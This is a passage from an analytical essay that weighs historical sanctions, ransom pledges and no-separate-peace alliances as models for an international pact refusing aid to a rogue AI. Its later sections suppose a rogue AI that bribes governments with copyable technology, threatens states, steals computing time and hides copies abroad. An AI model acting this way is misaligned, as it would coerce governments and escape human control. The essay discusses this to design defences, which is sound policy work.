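| Weakening the target's military | 10 | 22 | 31% |
| Other major policy changes | 10 | 26 | 28% |
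| All | 76 | 148 | 34% |

Sanctions succeeded in 46% of episodes where the two sides had been on cordial terms, but in only 18% where they had been antagonists.

The political scientist Robert Pape objected in 1997 that even a third was far too high. In an earlier version of the data, which had 115 cases, he accepted only five of the 40 claimed successes, or about 4% of all cases. Of the other 35, he thought that force had settled 18, that six were trade disputes and that three were unclear. In the remaining eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the concession demanded. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a success. If a government gives in after both an embargo and an air campaign, Hufbauer can credit the embargo with a contribution, while Pape asks whether it would have been enough alone.

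Both counts may miss some of the best results of sanctions. Hufbauer mentions that South Korea and Taiwan gave up their pursuit of nuclear weapons in the 1970s under the threat of sanctions. Daniel Drezner, one of the scholars who replied to him, found that sanctions are far more likely to work when they are threatened than after they are imposed. This resembles the selection effect in the alliance data, because the most frightening threats never have to be carried out.

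These figures don't measure whether the states that promised to withhold trade did so. In 1935 most League members kept their promises, but Italy still won its war. Sanctions badly hurt Iran's economy before 2014, but Hufbauer graded them a marginal failure at the time because Iran had not given up its nuclear ambitions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief, which shows how much a grade can depend on when the researcher assigns it.

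Compliance matters much more than persuasion for a no-aid pact, because the pact would succeed if the rogue AI failed to get what it needed, even if it never changed its mind. Hufbauer's closest category is probably sanctions meant to weaken a target's military, which succeeded in 10 of 32 cases. That rate doesn't predict how often a pact would work, because Hufbauer can count an embargo as a success even if the target's army still gets plenty of weapons.

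### Why third states break sanctions

In 2012 the EU cut Iran off from SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that most banks use for international payments. Iran could still sell natural gas to Turkey for Turkish lira, but it needed a way to bring the money home. Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* describes how Iranians used the lira to buy gold, which international sanctions did not yet cover. When direct exports attracted attention, couriers began carrying the gold to Dubai instead, mostly in hand luggage. The United Arab Emirates let each visitor bring in 50 kilograms. Turkey's gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. The August exports weighed 36 tons, which would have taken about 700 trips even with every courier carrying the full allowance.

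Turkey was a NATO ally of the United States, and the Emirates had been a military partner since 1994. Early finds that such cases are normal. In a statistical study of 96 American sanctions efforts between 1950 and 2002, he found that America's allies were far more likely than other countries to become major trading partners of the sanctioned states.

His explanation is mostly about profit. Private firms do the trading, and they go where profits are highest, often a rich, open economy with good connections to both sides. Dubai, for example, was close to Iran and had long traded with it. The firms' government then has a reason to protect them, and a US ally runs less risk in doing so because the United States doesn't want to lose a military partner over a trade dispute.

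Other governments help a target for political reasons and pay for it themselves, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba during the Cold War. Early expects this kind of help to be rarer because it takes a strong political motive and money to spare, and because governments normally prefer profitable trade when they can get it. China later supported Cuba with both aid and trade, which led Early to revise his theory slightly.

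Bryan Early estimates that a single major trading partner makes American sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in any given year. If sanctions would otherwise have a 10% chance of succeeding each year, this reduces it to 7%, and the chance of success over five years falls from 41% to 30%. The estimate rests on a correlation, and countries that are hard to coerce may also find such partners most easily, so the true effect could be smaller.

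Early points out that the harsher the sanctions, the more a trader can earn by ignoring them. Suppose a machine part normally costs 100, and false papers and a roundabout route add 20. If a few suppliers leave and the price in the target country rises to 130, a smuggler makes 10. If nearly all of them leave and the price rises to 200, the smuggler makes 80. Each country that starts to comply therefore raises the reward for those that don't.

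### When coalitions hold

One government usually leads a sanctions effort and has to persuade others to join. In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (1993), Lisa Martin explains that the others would prefer to leave the cost to the leader, so it has to make promises or threats that they believe. She argues that they are more likely to believe the leader if it has already accepted heavy costs or committed itself through an international institution, because backing down would then be embarrassing. In 99 cases since 1945, costly measures by the leader were associated with high levels of cooperation.

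In 1982 the United States used sanctions to try to make its European allies reduce their role in a Soviet gas pipeline. American firms lobbied against the sanctions, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. European governments had little reason to fear that Washington would escalate to a trade war.

Martin's evidence doesn't settle whether a leader's willingness to pay more makes its allies more willing to help, or the reverse. A serious crisis might increase both, even if neither influenced the other. She also notes that cases where no state took the lead might be missing from her data because no sanctions were imposed.

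States that join a sanctions coalition do not always stick to it, as Drezner shows in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000). Researchers had repeatedly found that sanctions with more international cooperation were no more successful than those with less, and sometimes less so. Drezner's explanation is that coalitions are fragile without an international organisation behind them. Governments join, come under pressure from their own businesses and gradually resume trading, and the target waits because it can foresee this.

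He finds that sanctions coalitions do much better with an organisation's support, mainly because it reassures members in advance that the others will keep up the sanctions. Punishing defectors afterwards matters less. This is encouraging for a no-aid pact among great powers, which would have to rely mainly on reassurance.

The UN may not be the right organisation, though. Early reports in Cato Unbound that he and Robert Spice studied 164 sanctions episodes between 1950 and 2002. Sanctions by the EU and the Arab League restrained their own members from becoming major trading partners of the target, but sanctions by the UN, the Organization of American States and the African states' organisation did not. Early and Spice think small organisations can watch their members more closely and are more likely to agree that the sanctions are needed.

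Drezner measured whether targets gave way, while Early and Spice measured whether members complied, so both results can be true. A UN resolution may make a target think that the coalition will last, even if many members still trade with the target. The embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990 fits both results. Hufbauer calls its coverage and participation unprecedented, but Early writes that states routinely violated it, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for years with the help of a large network of traders.

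### North Korea

The Security Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, and Russia and China voted for all of them. North Korea tested more than 120 ballistic missiles over the same period, so the sanctions were failing to change its behaviour while the Council was still united.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions, and the panel's mandate ended on 30 April. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Council's committee on North Korea still existed, but by August 2026 it might not have had a chair for the year. The November change to the sanctions list shows that the committee could still do some routine work.

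Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to replace the UN panel. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes it as a voluntary group. The MSMT can publish without the agreement of the Russian and Chinese experts who sat on the UN panel, but Russia and China can more easily dismiss its findings as the work of North Korea's opponents.

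The best evidence from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) is about North Koreans working abroad. In 2017 the UN Security Council told all countries to send these workers home by 2019, because the North Korean government takes most of their wages. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

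Of these, 20,000 to 70,000 were in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, leaving only about 600 to 1,300 in all other countries combined. By this estimate, roughly 98% of the workers were in two countries that had both voted for the ban. The wide ranges show that the numbers are uncertain, and the monitoring governments may find workers easier to count in some places than in others. But even if they have missed several thousand elsewhere, the ban has mostly held outside China and Russia, and North Korea still earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year from breaking it.

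China's record also shows how hard it is to judge compliance at any one moment. Between 10,000 and 20,000 workers went home from 2023 to 2025, which could have looked like enforcement, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. Russia uses a special visa scheme to disguise many of its workers as students, and some of them build military drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan. The monitoring team sent its findings to 35 governments for comment before publishing them, and it has little power to do more.

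North Korea's coal exports have also recovered, according to a human rights group in Seoul that traced the shipping network through China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The end of UN monitoring may have encouraged the trade, but Russia's need for North Korean help grew and China's own policy changed at around the same time, so the effects are hard to separate.

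North Korea also raises money by stealing cryptocurrency, which it can do without any foreign government's consent. According to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026), the United States estimates that North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, at least two and a half times what its workers abroad earned.

In late October 2026, the eleven countries and the EU called for continued enforcement. North Korea replied that sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). North Korea is probably right that sanctions have not made it give way.

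### Russia since 2022

Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the day after the invasion began, so the UN has never imposed sanctions over the war. The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others imposed their own. China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates did not join them and were free to keep trading with Russia.

The coalition was more determined than it had been in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Hufbauer writes that Western governments had trouble agreeing on sanctions then, mainly because Europe stood to lose much more trade than the United States. The sanctions they chose were too weak to stop Russia from supporting separatists in eastern Ukraine.

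After 2022, a lot of trade with Russia moved through other countries. European exports to Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Armenia rose steeply, and so did those countries' exports to Russia. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can enter Russia from them with few checks. Electronic parts also arrived through Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Many were ordinary chips used in both household appliances and missiles, so manufacturers had trouble knowing where they would end up. Russia often had to pay well above the normal price, which hurt it but also earned money for the middlemen.

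Russia found new buyers for its oil even more easily. The coalition wanted Russian oil to keep flowing so that world prices would not jump, but it tried to limit Russia's earnings by barring Western ships and insurers from handling oil sold above a set price. Russia assembled a fleet of older tankers that did not need Western shipping or insurance. India, which had bought very little Russian crude before the war, became one of its largest customers.

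Secondary sanctions, which penalize third parties for doing business with a sanctioned target, had a more immediate effect. Eric Lorber writes in Cato Unbound that when the United States used them against Iran, the Treasury told foreign companies they could do business in American financial markets or in Iran, but not both, and many left Iran.

In December 2023 President Biden gave the Treasury the power to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. A bank that earns 2% of its income from Russian trade and 60% from business that depends on dollars should stop the Russian trade if it sees more than about a 3% chance of losing the dollar business. So the threat can work even if the Treasury doesn't carry it out often. Large banks in China, Turkey and the Emirates soon began delaying or refusing payments from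 Russia, including some for goods that nobody had banned. Chinese and Turkish exports to Russia fell for a time.

The traders then moved to banks with less American business to lose, such as small local banks that had none. Russian importers also used chains of payment agents, and some bartered. In July 2025 the EU put two small Chinese banks near the Russian border on its sanctions list, which suggests that some of the payments had gone through them and that tracing such payments can take a long time.

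Russia made all this harder to track when it stopped publishing official trade data in April 2022, much as Italy did in 1935 (Kenyon, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, 2026). The war also turned Russia from a state that had helped enforce sanctions on North Korea into one that broke them. In an earlier report, MSMT complained that Russia had undermined a non-proliferation system it had previously upheld. Russia's formal obligations had not changed, but it now needed shells and workers more than it valued the ban.

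### Iran

Governments cannot agree on whether the UN sanctions on Iran exist. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Security Council lifted its earlier sanctions and created a way to restore them, known as snapback. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that vote, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to block the sanctions' return.

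France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. Two attempts in September to keep the sanctions lifted failed. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records one vote, in which only Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria were in favour and nine members were against. According to the UN Secretariat, the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. They include an asset freeze, a ban on arms deals and penalties aimed at Iran's missile programme.

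Russia and China deny that this happened, while the United States, Britain, France and several elected Council members say it did. Both sides repeated their positions at a June 2026 meeting, summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The Council had to vote on whether to hold the meeting. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

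Snapback had also restored the sanctions committee and authorised a panel of experts. The UN secretary-general proposed members for the panel, but the Council never approved them. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, again with eleven votes in favour, as Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported. The panel therefore expired without ever having members. Russia argued that the resolution behind the nuclear deal had expired in October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the subject, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

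The American delegate said that the two countries wanted to hide their own forbidden dealings with Iran. That may be true, but their legal position that the sanctions don't exist is more useful to them than secrecy, because it means a Chinese company that buys from Iran breaks no rule that its government recognises. As with the League's 1921 resolution, a state can trade as it likes and still say it is meeting its obligations.

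The United States has continued to enforce its own sanctions during a war with Iran. On the day of the vetoes, it targeted companies accused of using digital currencies to give Iran access to the financial system. France said it would study how to ensure that governments enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team like the one for North Korea, but it would have the same difficulty observing what happens inside China and Russia.

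### Where a ban on helping a rogue AI would leak

Sanctions are evaded most when the banned goods are common. Drezner cites trade theory suggesting that for easily replaced goods, only a supplier with more than half of the world's production can greatly affect the target's terms of trade. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so a no-aid pact might control these chips better than the coalition against Russia could control ordinary electronics. It would be less able to control electricity, buildings, older chips and labour. Members might do best to focus inspections on the few things a rogue AI could not replace.

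Rising prices would be a worse problem with a rogue AI than in ordinary sanctions. Iran and Russia have to pay smugglers with money they could spend elsewhere. A rogue AI could offer technology that it can copy for almost nothing, so it could keep raising its offer as more governments refused. In the earlier example with two states, an offer above 60 would tempt a government even if it expected the other to refuse, and only penalties could then deter it.

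Evasion weakens sanctions most when a great power protects it. North Korea could keep earning income from its workers abroad even if almost every other country sent them home, because China and Russia let theirs stay. Both are permanent members of the Security Council and could block any UN response. China also has much more compute than most countries, so a no-aid pact that relied on the Security Council would be enforced least in one of the places where a rogue AI was most likely to find compute.

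Secondary sanctions could help deter private companies from aiding a rogue AI. A cloud provider might turn away a suspicious customer, even one offering a good price, if serving that customer put the provider's supply of new chips at risk. The threat would work less well on a government that already had the chips it needed, or on a company with no other business to protect. North Korea's thefts suggest another limit, since an AI that could steal computing time would not need to persuade the owner of the computers.

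The pact's drafters could borrow the snapback rule, so that once an agreed body found a state was helping a rogue AI, penalties would begin unless members voted to stop them. They would need to apply the same rule to the inspectors' appointments and budget. Snapback restored the sanctions on Iran despite opposition from Russia and China, but the appointment of sanctions monitors could still be obstructed.

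## Pledges not to shelter, pay or make a separate peace with a common enemy

North Korea and Iran can break sanctions partly because they have friends on the Security Council. Terrorists and kidnappers have fewer friends there, and governments have found it much easier to promise in public that nobody will help them. Wartime allies have similarly promised not to make peace with the enemy alone. These pledges are the closest in form to a no-aid pact because they forbid dealing with an enemy.

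### General duties not to assist

Under Article 2(5) of the UN Charter, members must not assist any state against which the UN is taking preventive or enforcement action. The duty begins only once the UN acts, so a veto can block it. Security Council members discussed this duty in 2019 in connection with Libya, South Sudan, Somalia and Yemen, according to the United Nations. The UN had arms embargoes in all four places. In 2021, UN experts reported that the Libya embargo was "totally ineffective".

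The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, published a broader rule in 2001. Under Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is also responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would be wrongful for the helper to commit too. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* explains that the helper is responsible only for its own part and does not have to compensate victims for everything that followed. Lawyers disagree about how binding the articles are as a whole, but the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law in 2007.

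Governments disagreed over how much a state must know to be responsible for helping. In comments the United Nations collected on the draft, the Netherlands wanted to include states that "should have known" what their help was for, while Britain and the United States wanted a narrow reading. Under the narrow reading, a government that never asked who was renting its servers would probably not be held responsible.

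Neither rule would stop a state from renting a data centre to a rogue AI, because both concern help given to other states. They could apply to a country that helps a government sheltering the AI. But Article 16 applies only if the helper is bound by the same obligation, and a state outside the pact would have made no promise to refuse help to AI systems.

### How resolution 1373 bound every state

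When al-Qaeda attacked the United States in September 2001, a treaty against financing terrorism had been open for signature for more than a year and a half. Only four states had ratified it, and it needed 22 to enter into force. Seventeen days after the attacks, the Security Council made much of the treaty's content compulsory for all states.

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)* under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it order measures once it has found a threat to international peace. Like UN sanctions, these measures bind every member, so no parliament had to ratify them. Earlier Chapter VII resolutions had mostly dealt with a particular country or conflict, but this one applied to terrorism anywhere and had no end date.

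UN Security Council Resolution 1373 obliges states to make financing terrorism a crime, to freeze terrorists' money without delay, and to deny safe haven to people who plan or support attacks. They must also refrain from "any form of support, active or passive". The ban on passive support is important for a no-aid pact, because a government that knows a rogue AI is running in its territory and leaves it alone is giving passive support. The Council made these duties binding with the words "Decides that all States shall". It used the weaker phrase "calls upon" for other steps, such as joining the 1999 treaty on terrorist financing.

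In 2004 the Council used the same method in resolution 1540. According to the United Nations' summary, states must not support non-state actors that try to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A footnote defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which is close to the definition of a rogue AI. If lawyers accepted that software can be an "entity", every government would already have a duty not to help a rogue AI build a biological weapon, but would still be free to help it with almost anything else.

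Making law this way is fast, but some governments and lawyers object that fifteen states should not legislate for the rest. It also needs the consent of all five permanent members. They agreed in 2001 partly because each wanted other states to stop helping particular terrorists.

States have never agreed on who counts as a terrorist. Resolution 1373 does not define the term, and each government can decide whether to adopt another country's list of terrorist groups. The United States lists Hezbollah, for instance, but the UN does not. A state can therefore support an armed group and sincerely say that it supports no terrorists.

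### Compliance on paper and in practice

The Council set up a committee to monitor resolution 1373 and asked every state to report within 90 days. Many were late, but within about two years all 191 UN members at the time had sent at least one report. Reporting on resolution 1540 has been almost as complete. In the *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025), the 1540 Committee's chair said that 185 states had reported and eight had not, 21 years after the resolution. But only 39 states had submitted voluntary plans for carrying out the resolution, and the committee and its experts had visited four countries in the past year, all by invitation.

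The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) provides better evidence than states' own reports, which are easy to write. This intergovernmental body was founded in 1989 to fight money laundering and took on terrorist financing after the September 11 attacks. It has about 40 members, and it and its regional partners have persuaded more than 200 countries and territories to commit to its 40 recommendations. Assessors from other countries examine each country's laws, then visit to check whether it applies them. FATF (2022) collected the results for 120 countries.

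| What assessors examined | Share of countries with good results |
|---|---|
| Laws and regulations overall | 76% |
| Laws on who really owns companies | 52% |
| Supervision of banks and other firms in practice | 10% |
| Openness about company ownership in practice | 9% |
| Prevention by banks and other private firms in practice | about 3% |

The figure for laws overall was 36% in 2012, so governments had changed a great many laws in ten years. Much less had changed in banks and law firms, and FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach.

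There is a similar gap in the courts. A 2018 review found that only 29% of the countries assessed had prosecuted anyone for financing terrorism and 20% had convicted anyone, according to the United Nations' *Thematic summary assessment of gaps investigating and prosecuting the financing of terrorism* (2023). Some of the others may have had few terrorist financiers to prosecute, but the assessors are supposed to allow for that, and they still found serious deficiencies in 66% of countries. FATF (2025) put the share at 69%.

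### What happens to countries on the list

FATF cannot fine anyone and its recommendations are not binding, so it publishes lists instead. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their weaknesses by agreed dates under FATF's monitoring. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 of them in June 2026, and in October FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. The "black list", for the worst cases, contains Iran, North Korea and Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

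Most listed countries do what FATF asks. By October 2024 it had publicly identified 112 countries and territories and had removed 85 after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. In 2020 a Pakistani court jailed Hafiz Saeed for financing terrorism. India and the United States blame him for the 2008 attacks on Mumbai, and he had lived fairly openly in Lahore for years before he was jailed.

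The usual explanation is that listing frightens investors. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that international banks move money away from listed countries, and finds that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, International Monetary Fund, 2021) estimates that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026) finds a smaller drop of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and that inflows recover only partly after a country leaves the list.

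Other researchers have looked at bank lending, portfolio investment, direct investment and World Bank aid and found no significant link with listing. They think banks pay little attention to the lists because they can buy much more detailed information about individual clients. It is hard to say who is right, since countries get into financial trouble for many reasons around the time they are listed. But governments do make the reforms, and they may do so because they expect financial damage, whether or not it happens.

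A no-aid pact could copy this by having an inspectorate publish the names of countries whose data centres don't check their customers. Insurers, lenders and chip suppliers might then avoid doing business there. This would probably work on countries that want foreign investment in data centres, but it would work badly on Iran and North Korea, which have been on the black list for years. Countries would also be likely to pass good laws on checking customers well before they carried out the checks properly.

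### A promise not to shelter al-Qaeda

In the Doha agreement of February 2020, the Taliban promised not to host al-Qaeda or let it use Afghan territory to threaten the United States and its allies, in exchange for an American withdrawal from Afghanistan. American forces left in August 2021. Less than a year later, an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in central Kabul. American officials said that senior members of the Taliban's Haqqani faction had known he was there. The Taliban said they had no information about his presence.

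The Taliban had already received most of what they wanted, and could expect to be able to deny knowing about a single guest in a house. The United States found and killed him anyway, but did fairly little to the Taliban. It had already frozen Afghanistan's foreign reserves and refused to recognise the Taliban government, so it had few mild penalties left. A state that hid a rogue AI would need a bigger site than a house, but it could also deny knowing about it, and the AI might have copies elsewhere.

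### Pledges not to pay ransoms

In June 2013, the leaders of the G8 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia) met at Lough Erne in Northern Ireland and rejected paying ransoms to terrorists. That October, four Frenchmen whom al-Qaeda's North African branch had kidnapped in Niger came home after three years in captivity. *Le Monde* reported that the kidnappers had received more than €20 million, but the French government denied paying.

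The Security Council took up the G8's promise in January 2014 in resolution 2133, which calls upon states to keep terrorists from benefiting from ransoms. "Calls upon" is the weaker wording, but a binding rule already covered the most important case, al-Qaeda. In 2009 the Council had confirmed that its freeze on the group's assets also applied to ransom payments.

*Paying Ransoms, Europe Bankrolls Qaeda Terror* (2014), an investigation by Rukmini Callimachi in *The New York Times*, is the best-known evidence that governments paid anyway. She found that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had taken at least $125 million in ransoms since 2008, including $66 million in 2013, the year of the G8's promise. Nearly all of the money came from European governments, which used intermediaries, sometimes recorded the payments as development aid, and denied paying ransoms.

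The governments that paid ransoms were under obvious pressure to save their hostages. In January 2009 kidnappers seized two Swiss tourists, a German and a Briton, Edwin Dyer, near the border between Mali and Niger. Britain refused to make concessions, and al-Qaeda's North African branch killed Dyer. The other three went home, reportedly after a ransom was paid. A government that refuses may have to explain to a hostage's family, on television, why another family's relative survived. It faces no such pressure from the people a refusal might save in later years, because they don't know who they are.

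Suppose that paying a ransom is worth 10 units to the hostage's government, and that the money causes future kidnappings and attacks that do 30 units of harm, spread evenly over ten countries. The paying government suffers 3 units of that harm, so it gains 7 overall. If all ten countries have one hostage crisis each and pay, each gains 10 and loses 30. They would all do better if nobody paid, but each does better by paying, regardless of what the others do. This is harder to solve than an assurance problem, where a state wants to refuse if it trusts the others to refuse, because reassurance alone would not stop a government from paying.

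### Does refusing deter kidnappers?

The argument for refusing assumes that kidnappers avoid people whose governments don't pay. Brandt, George and Sandler tested something close to this in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016). They grouped countries by how often each made concessions and looked for changes in the rate at which terrorists kidnapped their citizens. They estimate that terrorists' successful negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013.

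*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), written by Mellon, Bergen and Sterman for the think tank New America, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It examined 1,185 cases of Westerners kidnapped by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken. But the policy greatly affected whether hostages were freed. Jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from the European Union and 25% of the Americans.

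Neither study settles the question. Comparing countries is difficult without knowing how many of their citizens were in dangerous places, and kidnappers often grab any foreigner they can and check passports later. An American hostage is also valuable for propaganda, even if nobody pays. The study of changes over time avoids some of these problems, but the expansion of groups such as al-Qaeda's North African branch may have increased both kidnappings and ransoms.

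A few governments refused to pay ransoms while many others paid, so kidnapping Westerners was profitable on average. The promised benefit of a universal ban has never had a fair test, because the ban has never been close to universal. Meanwhile, the governments that did refuse suffered the full consequences of refusing, and even they have softened. In 2015 President Obama kept the American policy of making no concessions but told hostages' families that they would not face prosecution for paying.

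After years in which criminals kidnapped hundreds of people, a 1991 Italian law let the authorities enforce a ban on ransom payments by freezing the assets of a victim's family. Kidnappings fell sharply, though better policing probably helped and some families may have stopped reporting them. Nobody could have frozen the French treasury's accounts in the same way to stop France from paying ransoms.

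In late 2023 more than 40 members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an American-led group of governments working against hackers who lock up computer systems for money, said that institutions under their national governments' authority should not pay ransoms. The pledge left out companies and most local governments, which make up a large share of the victims. In February 2024, for example, Washington County in Pennsylvania paid hackers nearly $350,000.

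The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. The statement can hardly have caused much of the drop, since the institutions it covered did not make most of the payments, and police broke up one of the largest gangs that year. But the pledge may be easier to keep than the G8's, because a ministry can often restore lost files from backups, while a hostage cannot be replaced.

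### The Pact of London and Russia's exit

In the Pact of London of 5 September 1914, Britain, France and Russia promised not to make peace separately during the war. They did so because Germany was fighting on two fronts, and if one ally left, the others would face the whole German army.

Russia kept the promise for more than three years and lost well over a million lives. The Provisional Government that replaced the tsar in March 1917 kept it too, and launched a new offensive that summer. The army then began to collapse. The Bolsheviks, who had promised peace, took power in November and did not feel bound by the tsar's treaties. They invited all the countries at war to negotiate, and when the Allies ignored the invitation, they signed an armistice with Germany in December and a peace treaty at Brest-Litovsk in March 1918. Russia gave up Ukraine, Poland, Finland and the Baltic provinces,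 which together held about a third of the old empire's people.

In November 1917 the British ambassador in Petrograd, George Buchanan, recommended that the Allies release Russia from its promise not to make a separate peace, because an exhausted country would leave anyway and would resent being held to it. Lloyd George was sympathetic, but the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, refused. Russia left the war anyway, and Germany moved dozens of divisions west and nearly broke the Allied lines in the spring of 1918. Romania had made the same promise when it joined the war, but Russia's exit left it surrounded by enemies, and it made its own peace in May.

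### France in June 1940

Britain and France repeated the promise in stricter form on 28 March 1940, declaring that neither would negotiate or conclude an armistice or peace treaty except by mutual agreement. Germany invaded France on 10 May, and France signed an armistice on 22 June, 86 days after the declaration.

The French government consulted Britain before breaking its promise. On 13 June the prime minister, Paul Reynaud, asked Churchill what Britain would do if France had to seek terms. Churchill was sympathetic but would not release France from the promise. Three days later the British cabinet agreed that France could ask about an armistice if the French fleet first sailed to British ports. It then suspended that answer and offered to merge the two countries. French ministers turned this down, Reynaud resigned, and his successor, Marshal Pétain, asked Germany for terms.

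By then the German army was in Paris, and France could have fought on only from North Africa. Most of the benefit would have gone to Britain. Germany offered terms that a French minister could defend, under which France kept a government, an unoccupied zone, its colonies and its fleet. Britain feared that Germany would seize the ships, so on 3 July it attacked a French squadron at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria, killing nearly 1,300 sailors of a country that had been its ally two weeks earlier.

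### Why the promise of 1942 held

On 1 January 1942, 26 governments signed the Declaration by United Nations and promised not to make a separate armistice or peace with their enemies. Another 21 signed before the war ended. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all kept the promise until Germany surrendered, even though the Soviet Union was at least as distrustful of its partners as Russia had been in 1914.

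The Soviet Union is the real test of such a pledge, because it did most of the fighting on land and in 1942 had lost a large part of its farmland and industry. But it had little to negotiate about with Hitler, who wanted to colonise the country and whose army had let some two million Soviet prisoners die by early 1942. Hitler had also broken a non-aggression pact with Stalin in the summer of 1941, so any new promise from him would have been worth very little. Stalin therefore had much less reason than Pétain had in 1940 to hope that an armistice would save something.

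Stalin's allies also paid part of the cost of the war. The United States sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion worth of trucks, food, aircraft and other supplies under Lend-Lease, its wartime aid programme. In January 1943 Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender, partly to reassure Stalin that they would not make a separate peace. By that summer the Soviet army was advancing, and staying in the war to share the victory became more attractive every month.

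The Axis experience in the same war shows how much this mattered. Germany, Italy and Japan had exchanged a nearly identical promise on 11 December 1941. Italy broke it in September 1943, after the Allies had taken Sicily and bombed Rome. The wording of the pledge and how solemnly governments made it cannot alone explain the difference.

The Allied promise may have been closer to failing than it looks. In 1943 German and Soviet intermediaries were in contact in Stockholm, and historians still disagree about whether Stalin was seriously interested or wanted to frighten his allies into opening a second front sooner. In March 1945 American officers met an SS general, Karl Wolff, in Switzerland to discuss the surrender of German forces in Italy. Stalin accused the Americans of negotiating a separate peace, and Roosevelt replied angrily. The declaration was not meant to prevent local surrenders,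 but the talks caused one of the worst quarrels of the alliance.

### Who bears the cost of refusing an AI

France in 1940 and the governments whose citizens were held hostage broke their promises when keeping their word would have meant an immediate loss for them alone and a benefit shared by everyone. A state that a rogue AI singled out for threats would be in much the same position.

A French ransom slightly raises the danger to other French travellers, whereas giving a rogue AI a French data centre might help it overthrow the French government along with the others. In the inequality used earlier, *d·L*, the harm a government expects to suffer from its own help, is small for a ransom and could be very large for a rogue AI. A government that understood this would have more reason to refuse than any ransom payer has had. But if it thinks another state will accept anyway, *d* shrinks and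 the government, like France when it pays a ransom, expects little harm from its own help.

The Allies dealt with this problem in 1942 by sharing the burden. Suppose that one of ten states is under threat, that it would lose 40 units by refusing the AI, and that its refusal would benefit each of the ten by 10. Without help, it ends up 30 worse off if it refuses. If each of the other nine gives it 4, it receives 36, and all ten states end up 6 better off. In practice the help might be medicines, electricity, repairs to hacked networks or access to AI technology. It would have to be ready in advance, because a government with a week to decide would not wait for nine parliaments to approve it. Some governments would also exaggerate the threat to get help.

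Governments are also more likely to make a deal with an enemy they trust to keep it. Kidnappers usually free the people they have been paid for, because they want the next government to pay too. Hitler, by contrast, had destroyed other governments' trust in his promises by 1942. Members of a no-aid pact could make it easier to refuse a rogue AI by sharing any evidence that it had cheated an earlier partner. An AI that had so far behaved well would be harder to refuse.

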